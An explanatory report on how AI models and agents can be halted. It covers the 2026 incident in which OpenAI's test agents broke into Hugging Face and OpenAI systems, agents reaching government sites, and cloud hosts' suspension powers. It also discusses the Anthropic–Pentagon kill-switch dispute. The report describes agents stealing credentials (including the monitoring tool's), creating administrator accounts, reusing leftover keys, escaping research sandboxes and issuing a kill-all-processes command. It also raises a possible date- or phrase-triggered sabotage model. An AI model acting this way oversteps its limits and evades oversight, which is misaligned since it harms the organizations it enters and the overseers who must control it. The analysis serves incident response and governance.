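The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one place to gaining administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The attack began on a Saturday, so a defender who first looked on Monday would have been too late to contain it.

Hugging Face ended the attack from its own side. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian site noze of the company's later report, puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team cut network access. That was about 46 hours after the first command OpenAI has confirmed on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company also closed the flaws the attackers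 had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

Accounts differ on how long Hugging Face took to react. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday. Hugging Face's own disclosure, written on a Thursday, places detection "earlier this week". The two accounts may be compatible, since noze reports that several security tools raised signals during the attack but nobody connected them in time.

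Some of the attacking agents had stopped before Hugging Face cut them off. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on July 12, and they don't know why. A fixed time limit on each run probably doesn't explain this, because agents from two batches with different starting times stopped together. The remaining agents kept going. noze reports 7,677 actions on July 11, 3,892 on July 12, and 1,130 on July 13.

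Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the attack with commercial hosted models (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines. A defender that relies only on hosted models would face the same problem if a developer withdrew them during an attack.

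#### OpenAI finds its own agents

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI discovered its own role through what seemed to be a separate problem. On July 19, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which responders linked to ExploitGym. During the cleanup, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service in its own investigation. Neither company could have been confident that the incidents were linked without the other's evidence.

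By then the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI could have ended it at any point by stopping its own test runs. On July 19, six days after Hugging Face cut the attackers off, other agents were still working inside OpenAI's systems.

#### How long OpenAI took to stop them

The entries for July 19 in OpenAI's timeline allow an unusually exact measurement:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
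| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the test problem they had been set |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55, July 20 | Responders delete the administrator account |

The first stop came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert and three minutes after the agents had finished their task. Investigation probably took up most of those hours, since the alert did not at first point to ExploitGym, so execution time in the sense used here would be shorter.

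The administrator account lasted more than seven hours after the stop began. In the first hours of July 20, responders also ended six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts. They had to arrange for files to be removed from another company's storage service. If OpenAI had only cut the agents off from their model, all of this would have remained.

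Agents can use leftovers like these even if they did not create them. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Halting only the first model would not have prevented this.

OpenAI then widened the halt. On July 20 it blocked all new ExploitGym runs and at first denied its research agents any outbound network access. By July 23 it had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the model, including models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that had still been receiving a little traffic, which shows that a company can miss a running copy of its own model. OpenAI may have decided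 on this wider shutdown some days after July 19, so the dates don't show exactly how long the shutdown took to carry out.

Of the two main accounts of the incident, the one by Wijk and colleagues deserves more trust than OpenAI's. They read transcripts of the agents' work, took no payment (though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models) and could publish their conclusions, subject to OpenAI's right to remove confidential details. But they did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the evidence about the alerts, the delays and the clean-up comes from OpenAI itself.

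OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner. It is now drawing up severity levels that trigger a response, and plans to specify who may pause or end an agent's activity and who may approve resuming it. These changes are sensible. On June 27, the staff on call had evidence of misbehavior in a running test and a way to stop the test, and a written rule would have made it easier to choose the cautious option.

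### When the owner learns late

An organization can protect its systems from an agent only if it knows the agent has been there. Hugging Face noticed without being told. In Australia, OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI knew of it in August and told the government in September. In the weeks between, the government had no reason to search its logs or change credentials unless its own monitoring had caught the intrusion. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized for the models' access to Australian government sites and acknowledged that the company had handled the matter badly.

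On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US federal websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, and stopping the agents doesn't remove those copies.

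After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases of its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and entered the live systems of real organizations. Anthropic could no longer stop those agents, but it could tell the organizations to look for what the agents had left behind.

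### Pausing training and internal use

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and software adjusts the model's weights according to the results. Pausing this training therefore also stops agents that are working on those tasks. OpenAI paused such training twice in 2026, in July after the Hugging Face attack and again in September.

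OpenAI also paused staff use of a model in a separate episode and later restored limited access. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, one problem OpenAI reported was that the model found many stuck programs and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to end on its part of the system. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI made its first new controls deliberately strict, then loosened them because they interrupted harmless work too often. It says it has seen no serious evasion of its safeguards since access resumed.

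The September pause began with one training run, in which an agent that should have had only a stored copy of the web reached the live internet on September 20. OpenAI stopped the run. It operated the loop, owned the network and knew whose agent it was, so, unlike in July, it didn't need another company to supply missing information. OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further.

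That wording leaves out less capable models, and also the most capable ones when they are used without tools, such as to summarize a document pasted into a chat. The pause probably didn't affect customers' agents either, because OpenAI later described what it restarted as training and "internal inference". Not every agent inside the company stopped. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to test whether they could escape its research environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI made repairs.

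The pause ended on October 1, after 11 days by OpenAI's count. That count starts on September 20, the day of the incident, but the Los Angeles Times dates the decision to halt training to September 25. If both are right, the wider pause lasted about six days, and OpenAI's figure includes the time when only the first run was stopped. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, Singh's Reuters report of October 23, dates the incident to September 2, which is probably a mistake because it does not fit the 11 days.

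It is harder to judge whether OpenAI met its own condition for restarting. The company had promised to confirm that the gap was closed, but The Geek reports that OpenAI could not establish the exact route the model had taken. OpenAI could therefore be sure only that it had closed the gaps it had found. The day before it announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. OpenAI has since barred live internet access during the training of its most advanced models, which protects against some gaps nobody has found. It has also said it expects to pause again.

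## Cloud hosts and model marketplaces

OpenAI could pause its own training and tests because it controlled the machines they ran on. A developer that sells its model through a cloud company may not control the copies that serve that company's customers. What the developer and the cloud host can each do depends on which of them runs the model. The host runs models offered in its cloud catalogue, while the developer runs those sold through a marketplace listing.

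| Offering | Who runs the model | Who can remove it from this channel | Who can cut off one customer | Who can watch prompts for misuse | Can the developer act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | No |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | Probably not |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic or AWS | Anthropic or AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
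| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google | Google | Google | Probably not |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft | Anthropic or Microsoft | Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Probably not |

Amazon and Anthropic document their arrangements in detail. The "probably not" entries are inferred from who runs the model. A developer could in theory build a remote switch into the software it delivers to a host, but none of these companies is known to have done so. Microsoft's powers over Claude in Foundry are also inferred, from its control of sign-in and billing.

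Bedrock recently added OpenAI's proprietary models. GPT-5.5 runs on Bedrock's own inference engine, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on September 8. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) adds that customers can set up Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to use Bedrock's copy of Astra. If OpenAI closed its own service, a programmer with this setup could probably keep using both Codex and Astra, because AWS would be running the model.

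### Taking a model off Bedrock

To halt Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic has to ask AWS, whose engineers would then have to block several access points. AWS's product page *Claude Fable 5* lists two endpoints for the model. The one AWS recommends can route requests between regions. A request from central Canada, for example, may run there or in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. If engineers blocked the model only in Oregon, the endpoint might route requests to the other regions.

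AWS explained when it launched OpenAI's models that Bedrock queues requests when demand is high instead of rejecting them. Engineers halting a model would therefore also have to empty the queue or let the waiting requests finish.

Customers can fine-tune some Bedrock models on their own data, and these customized copies are easier to overlook. In its *Service Terms* of May 2026, AWS (2026) promises each customer exclusive use of the customized model and says that the original developer cannot access it. A developer that wanted to remove every version of its model would have to rely on AWS to find these copies too.

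Some narrow controls come with the model. Fable 5 on Bedrock includes classifiers that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the customer's software receives a success code with a note that the model refused. Software that checks only for error codes will treat the refusal as an answer and won't switch to another model. Removing the whole model produces an error, which is much more likely to trigger a switch.

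AWS doesn't appear to publish a target time for removing a model in an emergency. The closest public evidence is from 2025, when Bedrock lagged by two days as Anthropic rolled out a routing fix, though that was not an emergency stop.

### Shared control on Claude Platform on AWS

On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic can remove a model just as it would from its own API. Requests pass through a gateway that AWS controls, which obtains a signed token for Anthropic on behalf of the customer's account. A request fails if that account lacks the necessary permission. AWS could therefore refuse tokens to one customer or to all of them. Anthropic also shows how a customer's administrators can use these permissions to block a single function, such as large batch jobs, without affecting ordinary requests.

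Cutting off a customer's access may not stop an agent that is already running. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service runs agents on a customer's behalf. A session bought through AWS can continue for up to six hours without a message from the customer before it needs fresh authentication. If AWS cut off a customer at noon, a session that began at 11:30 a.m. might keep running until 5:30 p.m. unless Anthropic stopped it. Sessions bought directly from Anthropic have no such limit.

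Customers can also set a monthly spending limit, after which their requests fail. The limit is a poor emergency stop because spending figures can lag by about two hours. A runaway agent could keep running past the limit during that time, and the customer would have to pay for the excess.

AWS can close only its own route to Anthropic's platform. A customer that AWS has banned could apply to Anthropic for a direct account and would need to change little in its software, because both services use the same request format. Anthropic can close the direct account too, but only if it knows about the ban and agrees with it.

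For customer workspaces created since September 18, 2026, Anthropic processes requests on AWS infrastructure, so Amazon owns the machines even though Anthropic operates the model. AWS could therefore also take the machines away, a blunter option that would affect every customer whose work ran on them.

### Planned retirement and immediate removal

Hosts routinely remove models, usually with months of warning. AWS's *Model lifecycle* describes the process for models that joined Bedrock on or after September 7, 2026. Each has a published date before which AWS will not retire it, followed by a notice period of six months for most models and 45 days for others. During the notice period, new customers can't start using the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity. On the final day, AWS removes the model from all its regions.

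Even after a model's retirement date, a customer can keep using it under a private arrangement with the developer, so the date is weak evidence that nobody is still running the model.

AWS, like Google, sets its own retirement dates and tells customers to ignore those that developers publish. In *GPT-6 Astra*, AWS promises to keep the model until at least September 8, 2027, and to give at least six months' notice before retiring it. Amazon can retire models it both develops and hosts without consulting another company. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reported that AWS had scheduled its Nova Premier model for retirement on September 14, 2026, and related image and video models for September 30.

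These promises did not protect customers from a sudden halt. Fable 5 joined Bedrock on June 9, 2026, and its product page lists a retirement date no earlier than June 9, 2027, but Anthropic suspended the model worldwide later in June 2026.

AWS's lifecycle policy sets out no emergency procedure for most models. It mentions one exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including their exceptions for safety and compliance. This arrangement is better for halting because customers have advance warning that the notice period may not apply. It also gives OpenAI more say over when the model is retired, although AWS still has to remove it.

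Under the *Service Terms*, AWS may change or discontinue Claude Platform on AWS at any time, and it promises prior notice only "where practicable under the circumstances". On Bedrock, AWS treats other companies' models as third-party content and applies its marketplace rules to the models those companies sell. Its private contracts with the developers presumably also cover withdrawal, but Amazon and Anthropic have not published their contract, so outsiders can't tell how quickly AWS must act if Anthropic asks it to take down a model.

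### The right to suspend a customer

AWS's general terms cover removing a customer's content in more detail than removing a model. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or a material term of the contract, it notifies the customer, who has two business days to remove the content or disable access to it. If the customer does neither, AWS may remove the content or disable access itself, or suspend the service if it can't isolate the content.

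AWS can skip the wait if the content is illegal, if it may disrupt or threaten AWS's services, or if a law or a government "order or request" calls for action. By including requests, AWS reserves the right to act even when no official has ordered it to.

Bedrock has a looser procedure for suspected misuse of a model. AWS emails the customer to ask about its activity. If the customer breaks the rules or doesn't answer, AWS may suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock, so AWS tells customers to monitor the inbox registered to their account.

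Anthropic also has rights over customers on Bedrock, because it is the legal seller of Claude there. Its contract with those customers, which AWS reproduces in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, lets Anthropic suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is violating its usage policy, but Anthropic needs AWS to carry out the suspension. Alibaba has no comparable role for its Qwen models, because AWS itself sells them on Bedrock and Alibaba has published the weights.

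| Action | Notice to the customer |
|---|---|
| AWS retires a Bedrock model as planned | Usually six months, sometimes 45 days |
| Anthropic ends a Bedrock customer's contract without giving a reason | 30 days |
| AWS removes content that breaches its terms | Two business days to fix the problem |
| Anthropic suspends a customer for suspected misuse or an attack on its services | None required, but Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to notify |
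| Anthropic ends a contract because the law forbids the service | Takes effect as soon as Anthropic gives notice |
| AWS removes illegal or threatening content, or complies with a government order or request | None beforehand; prompt notice afterwards unless the law forbids it |

Anthropic may also suspend customers if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, so customers can lose access even if they did nothing wrong.

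Google and Microsoft have reserved similar powers. Google Cloud's standard terms in 2025 gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before Google could suspend them. Google could act immediately if it saw a threat to its service or other customers, suspected an intruder was using the account, or believed the law required it. Microsoft's standard agreement for online services set no fixed period, but Microsoft promised to give notice first unless it reasonably believed it had to act immediately, and to suspend no more of the service than necessary. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so these terms are only a guide to how a host would treat a bank or a ministry.

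### Who reads the prompts

The rules on who may look for misuse on Bedrock changed twice in 2026. As late as April, AWS said that its abuse detection was fully automated and that no human had access to what customers sent or received.

This changed temporarily in June. InfoQ reported that customers could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if they agreed to share data with Anthropic, which kept it for 30 days and could have people review it during that time. AWS added a matching consent clause to its terms on June 10 and removed it in the September 1 version, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' contracts.

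When AWS began selling Claude Fable 5.1, it explained that Anthropic classes the model as a "Covered Model", which means additional rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever customers buy it (AWS, 2026). On Bedrock, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and software checks them for abuse. AWS staff may then read some of them. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access but does not receive the material. The same rules now apply to Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.2.

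AWS enforces the condition through a setting on the customer's account. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must explicitly permit review by AWS before they can use these models. Without that permission, Bedrock rejects their requests. A company's administrators can also forbid the setting throughout the organization. They might do this only to protect confidential data, but it also halts all their staff's use of the Fable models.

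AWS gives different accounts of how much its staff may read. Its abuse-detection page says people may review Fable traffic only if a classifier has flagged it, but its data-retention page says AWS may review "any request" to these models. The contract wording recorded by ConductAtlas is broader, allowing AWS to review prompts and answers whenever it detects a potential violation, apparently on any Bedrock model. AWS promises in its documentation not to review content unless the model's developer requires it, but customers have to trust AWS to keep that promise.

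OpenAI's proprietary models have lighter monitoring on Bedrock. AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, also for up to 30 days, and uses software to look for abuse. If the classifier missed a misuse campaign, AWS would have no stored traffic from it to investigate, whereas with the Fable models it could search the previous month's traffic.

The Fable monitoring also has a gap. Until December 31, 2026, no records are retained for customers that qualify for a program called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. AWS plans to resume retention for them after that, but to let them supply the storage and control the encryption keys. A hospital has good reasons to want this control, but anyone who can withdraw a key, including an intruder who has taken over the hospital's account, can presumably stop AWS from reading the records. The plan therefore protects against misuse only if AWS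 also blocks the model when it loses access to the records.

The September arrangement protects customers' confidentiality better than the June one but is probably worse at detecting new attacks. Anthropic, which knows its model best, cannot see Bedrock prompts, and the AWS reviewers who can see them may not recognize a new kind of jailbreak. AWS's May terms let it give developers information about a customer's use, as long as that excludes the customer's content. A reviewer could perhaps warn Anthropic that a jailbreak was spreading but might be unable to send an example. Anthropic would then have to reconstruct the attack before training a classifier to stop it.

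### Hosts that cut off customers

A host can disable a customer's AI services without reading any prompts, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military customer. On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, of a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense.

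Smith said Microsoft had examined its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but not the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The halt left other services in place, including Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft was also slow to act. Smith's announcement came fifty days after the article. The *Guardian* later reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to AWS. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the unit probably kept the recordings. A public review gives a customer time to leave, although Microsoft could hardly have acted on the first day without trusting a newspaper's account over its customer's.

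Microsoft acted much faster in suspending Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's services, including Outlook email and Teams messaging. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension and that it had paid for the services. Microsoft restored them by July 30.

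Nayara's case involved office software, not an AI model, but a host could cut off access to a model through the same kind of account controls. The decision was only partly Microsoft's own, since it was responding to European sanctions, but Microsoft chose to apply them to an Indian company's accounts in India. Its quick reversal suggests that a host can be able to cut off access quickly and still have a poor understanding of when it should.

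Amazon's suspension of the social network Parler in January 2021 shows how little warning a host may give. Amazon objected to violent posts on Parler after the attack on the US Capitol. On January 9, it told Parler that it would stop hosting it late the next day, and it did. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with another host. A company that only uses a hosted model could switch much sooner, because it doesn't have to move a whole website.

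### How much a host needs to know

Critics of giving hosts a larger role in safety object that hosts see too little to judge whether a model is dangerous. A host did not train the model, may not have seen the developer's tests, and has usually promised customers not to look at their data. In May 2025, for example, Microsoft reported that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. Four months later, it disabled services to an Israeli military unit because of press reports and its own records.

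The objection has more force against withdrawing a model than against suspending a customer. To suspend a customer, a host needs evidence about that customer, such as its identity, its purchases and any breach of contract. The host can often get this from billing records, complaints or flagged prompts without knowing much about the model. To withdraw a model from everyone, the host needs reason to think the model is dangerous in other customers' hands too, perhaps because a jailbreak defeats its safeguards, and finding this out usually takes testing. Hosts can do some of the testing themselves, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a host may raise the alarm about a model it sells.

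Even a single customer's misuse can be hard to detect from one channel. Suppose each company investigates an account after 30 flagged prompts in a month, and an attacker sends 60 such prompts that month, split equally among Bedrock, Foundry and Anthropic's API. AWS sees 20 and takes no action. Anthropic runs the other two services and could add up the remaining 40, but only if it can tell that both accounts belong to the same person. The companies could solve much of this problem by sharing the identities of suspended customers, without sharing any prompts.

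Mistakenly suspending one customer also does less harm than mistakenly withdrawing a model that thousands depend on, so a host can reasonably act against a customer on weaker evidence. A host that has doubts about a model but too little evidence to remove it could close it to new customers while the developer investigates. AWS already closes models to new customers when they are approaching retirement.

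## Copies that the developer cannot switch off

AWS can reach the copies of Claude on Bedrock over a network, but some customers run a model where neither the developer nor a cloud company's head office can reach it. Armies and intelligence agencies do this to protect secrets, and other customers do it so that a foreign supplier can't cut them off. To halt such a copy, the developer has to persuade the customer to shut it down, and may never learn whether the customer did.

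### What a remote halt needs

A developer can halt a copy on somebody else's machines by sending a command or by building in a date after which the copy stops working.

To shut down a copy of its model remotely, a developer needs a network path to the machines and permission to stop the programs they run. On Bedrock, Anthropic lacks that permission. An air-gapped installation has no connection to outside networks, and staff bring in updates on storage media or through a guarded transfer system. The developer couldn't send a shutdown command there even if it had an administrator's password.

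An expiry date can halt a copy that has no network connection. The software that runs the model checks a signed license file and stops the model after the date in the file. To halt the copy, the developer withholds the next file, but the model keeps running until the current license expires. If each license lasts 90 days and the need for a halt is equally likely to arise on any of them, the wait averages 45 days and can reach 90. Daily licenses would be much faster, but somebody would have to carry a new file into a secure building every day, and one missed delivery would stop the model for a customer who had done nothing wrong.

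The customer may also be able to defeat the check. Whoever administers the machines can set back their clocks, or copy unencrypted weights to software that doesn't check for a license. The developer can make this harder by encrypting the weights and relying on a tamper-resistant chip that releases the key only while the license is valid.

| Arrangement | Network path for the developer | Operator rights for the developer | Expiring license or key |
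|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on the US military's classified systems | No | No | Apparently none |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped system | No | Only if Google staff operate it | Unclear |
| Sovereign cloud | Depends on the design | Depends on the contract | Possible |
| Published weights on a user's own machines | No | No | No |

A sovereign cloud is one that a country or its companies control, often using a foreign supplier's software. Some are air-gapped, while others stay connected to the supplier for updates and support, so no one can tell from the label alone whether the supplier could shut one down.

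Google sells an air-gapped form of Google Distributed Cloud that, as the company described it in 2025, runs on the customer's premises, never needs to connect to Google, and can run Gemini models. The operator may be Google, a partner company or the customer's own staff. Google writes the updates, but the operator has to bring them in and install them. A customer whose own staff operate the system can therefore keep an old version of Gemini running after Google has withdrawn it everywhere else. If Google's staff operate it, Google could order them to stop the model, although the customer controls the building and could refuse to let them in.

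### Could Anthropic switch off the military's Claude?

The best evidence about a real isolated installation comes from two lawsuits between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025). US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Since March 2025, the Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

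Anthropic's terms barred the Department of War from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which excluded it from the Department's contracts.

#### The claim and the sworn answer

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the Department's technical case. In a March 2 memo, he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In a sworn declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

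Part of his evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In any case, asking a contractor how it is using a model is very different from being able to stop that use.

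Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a declaration of his own. As *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him, Anthropic "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" in military use. Judge Rita Lin set out the details in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

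- Anthropic hands the model to the Department or a main contractor and has no further part in running it.
- The model doesn't change after delivery, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down.
- Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts. A monitor attached to Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.
- The ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons is only a term in a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

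In his next declaration, dated March 24, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but his account is convincing because the Department was in a good position to disprove it. The Department's own staff and contractors run the systems he described, and they could have pointed to a connection, an Anthropic login or an expiring key if there had been one. The government changed its argument instead, and in August Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access.

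Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington, limits the company's claim to classified environments under "existing arrangements". A future contract could have different terms, and other government uses of Claude already differ. In 2025, for instance, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem.

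#### Influence through the next version

In its revised argument, the government said Anthropic could sabotage a model before delivering it. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model to replace the old one completely, because it can't patch a model the way a software company patches a program. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, a government lawyer argued at a hearing in March that Anthropic might manipulate such updates to interfere with military operations. Judge Lin wondered aloud why asking questions would make anyone suspect a company of building in a kill switch.

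Sabotage of this kind is technically possible. A developer could try to train a model to refuse work after a certain date, or whenever its input contained a particular phrase, and the model would not need a network connection. The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, but a test that never includes the date or the phrase wouldn't reveal the behavior. Judge Lin observed that the Department never discussed in its records why its tests would be inadequate. She also noted that many other suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

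#### Two courts, two laws

On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on the designation before her. The law behind the designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, and found no reason to think that a company arguing openly about contract terms would commit such acts. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

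The appeals court in Washington handled the other designation, made under a 2018 procurement security law. In April it asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker predicted that if the appeals judges read the evidence as Judge Lin had, the technical case for this designation would fail too.

On September 25, the court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic had denied having a kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority responded that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't go on using systems "trapped in amber". The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label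 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges also relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks.

The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. Anthropic can influence what it delivers but can't reach a copy already in use. The appeals court's decision rests on Anthropic's influence over what it delivers, so it is not evidence that Anthropic could have stopped Claude during an operation. Anthropic may seek further review.

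Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on its product. Her reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage, but suppliers now have to plan for the majority's. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that delivered a model with an expiring license would presumably be an even clearer risk than Anthropic, because the license would let the supplier stop a copy already in use.

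### Who can still halt an isolated copy

The customer's administrators can stop a model on their own machines, and so can a contractor or cloud provider that runs the machines for them. The developer can ask any of them to stop it. Suppose Anthropic found a severe jailbreak through its public service, and it also worked on Claude Gov. Anthropic could warn the Department and prepare a repaired version, but the old version would keep running until the Department switched it off or finished testing the replacement.

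The Department's attempt to stop using Claude shows how dependence can delay a customer. In early March, its chief information officer ordered units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies had acted sooner, after President Trump told them on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management, for example, announced that it had immediately blocked access to Claude. The 180 days were for replacing Claude throughout a vast organization and its contractors' work, so they are a poor measure of how quickly an administrator could stop one installation. But a customer that needs months to find a substitute will hesitate to stop the model, even if it can do so in minutes.

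The developer can also refuse to supply the next version. The installed copy will keep working, but the customer will find it less useful as newer models appear. This puts real pressure on the customer, as the appeals court recognized, but far too slowly to help in an emergency.

The model also keeps whatever behavior the developer trained into it before delivery. If Claude Gov was trained to refuse a certain kind of request, it can keep refusing without any connection to Anthropic. Users can still try to jailbreak it, though, and Anthropic would not see their attempts.

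### Published and stolen weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run their own copy, so the operators may be unknown, unlike the operator of an isolated government installation. The developer can close the download page and withdraw permission to use the model, which may persuade law-abiding companies to stop, but it can't disable existing copies. For example, when Hugging Face's investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines in July 2026, the model's developer could not have switched it off.

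Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because the developer may not know who has them or where they are. A thief also has no reason to respect a license. Every copy still needs hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it, so a cloud company or data-center operator that discovers an unauthorized copy can shut it down. Any other copies will keep running until someone finds them.

### Assurance against a remote shutdown

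A customer that depends on a model, whether a hospital or an army, has good reason to refuse a remote off switch. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or change critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute is right on this point, because a developer could halt the model by mistake, under pressure from another government, or because an intruder had stolen its credentials.

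Anthropic didn't ask for a way to switch off the Department's copies of Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Anthropic publicly promised to avoid disrupting military operations if the Department moved. The company's best defense in court was that it could neither see nor stop what the Department did with Claude. That also means its two restrictions depend entirely on the Department's willingness to obey them. If an official used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could complain or end the contract only if it found out.

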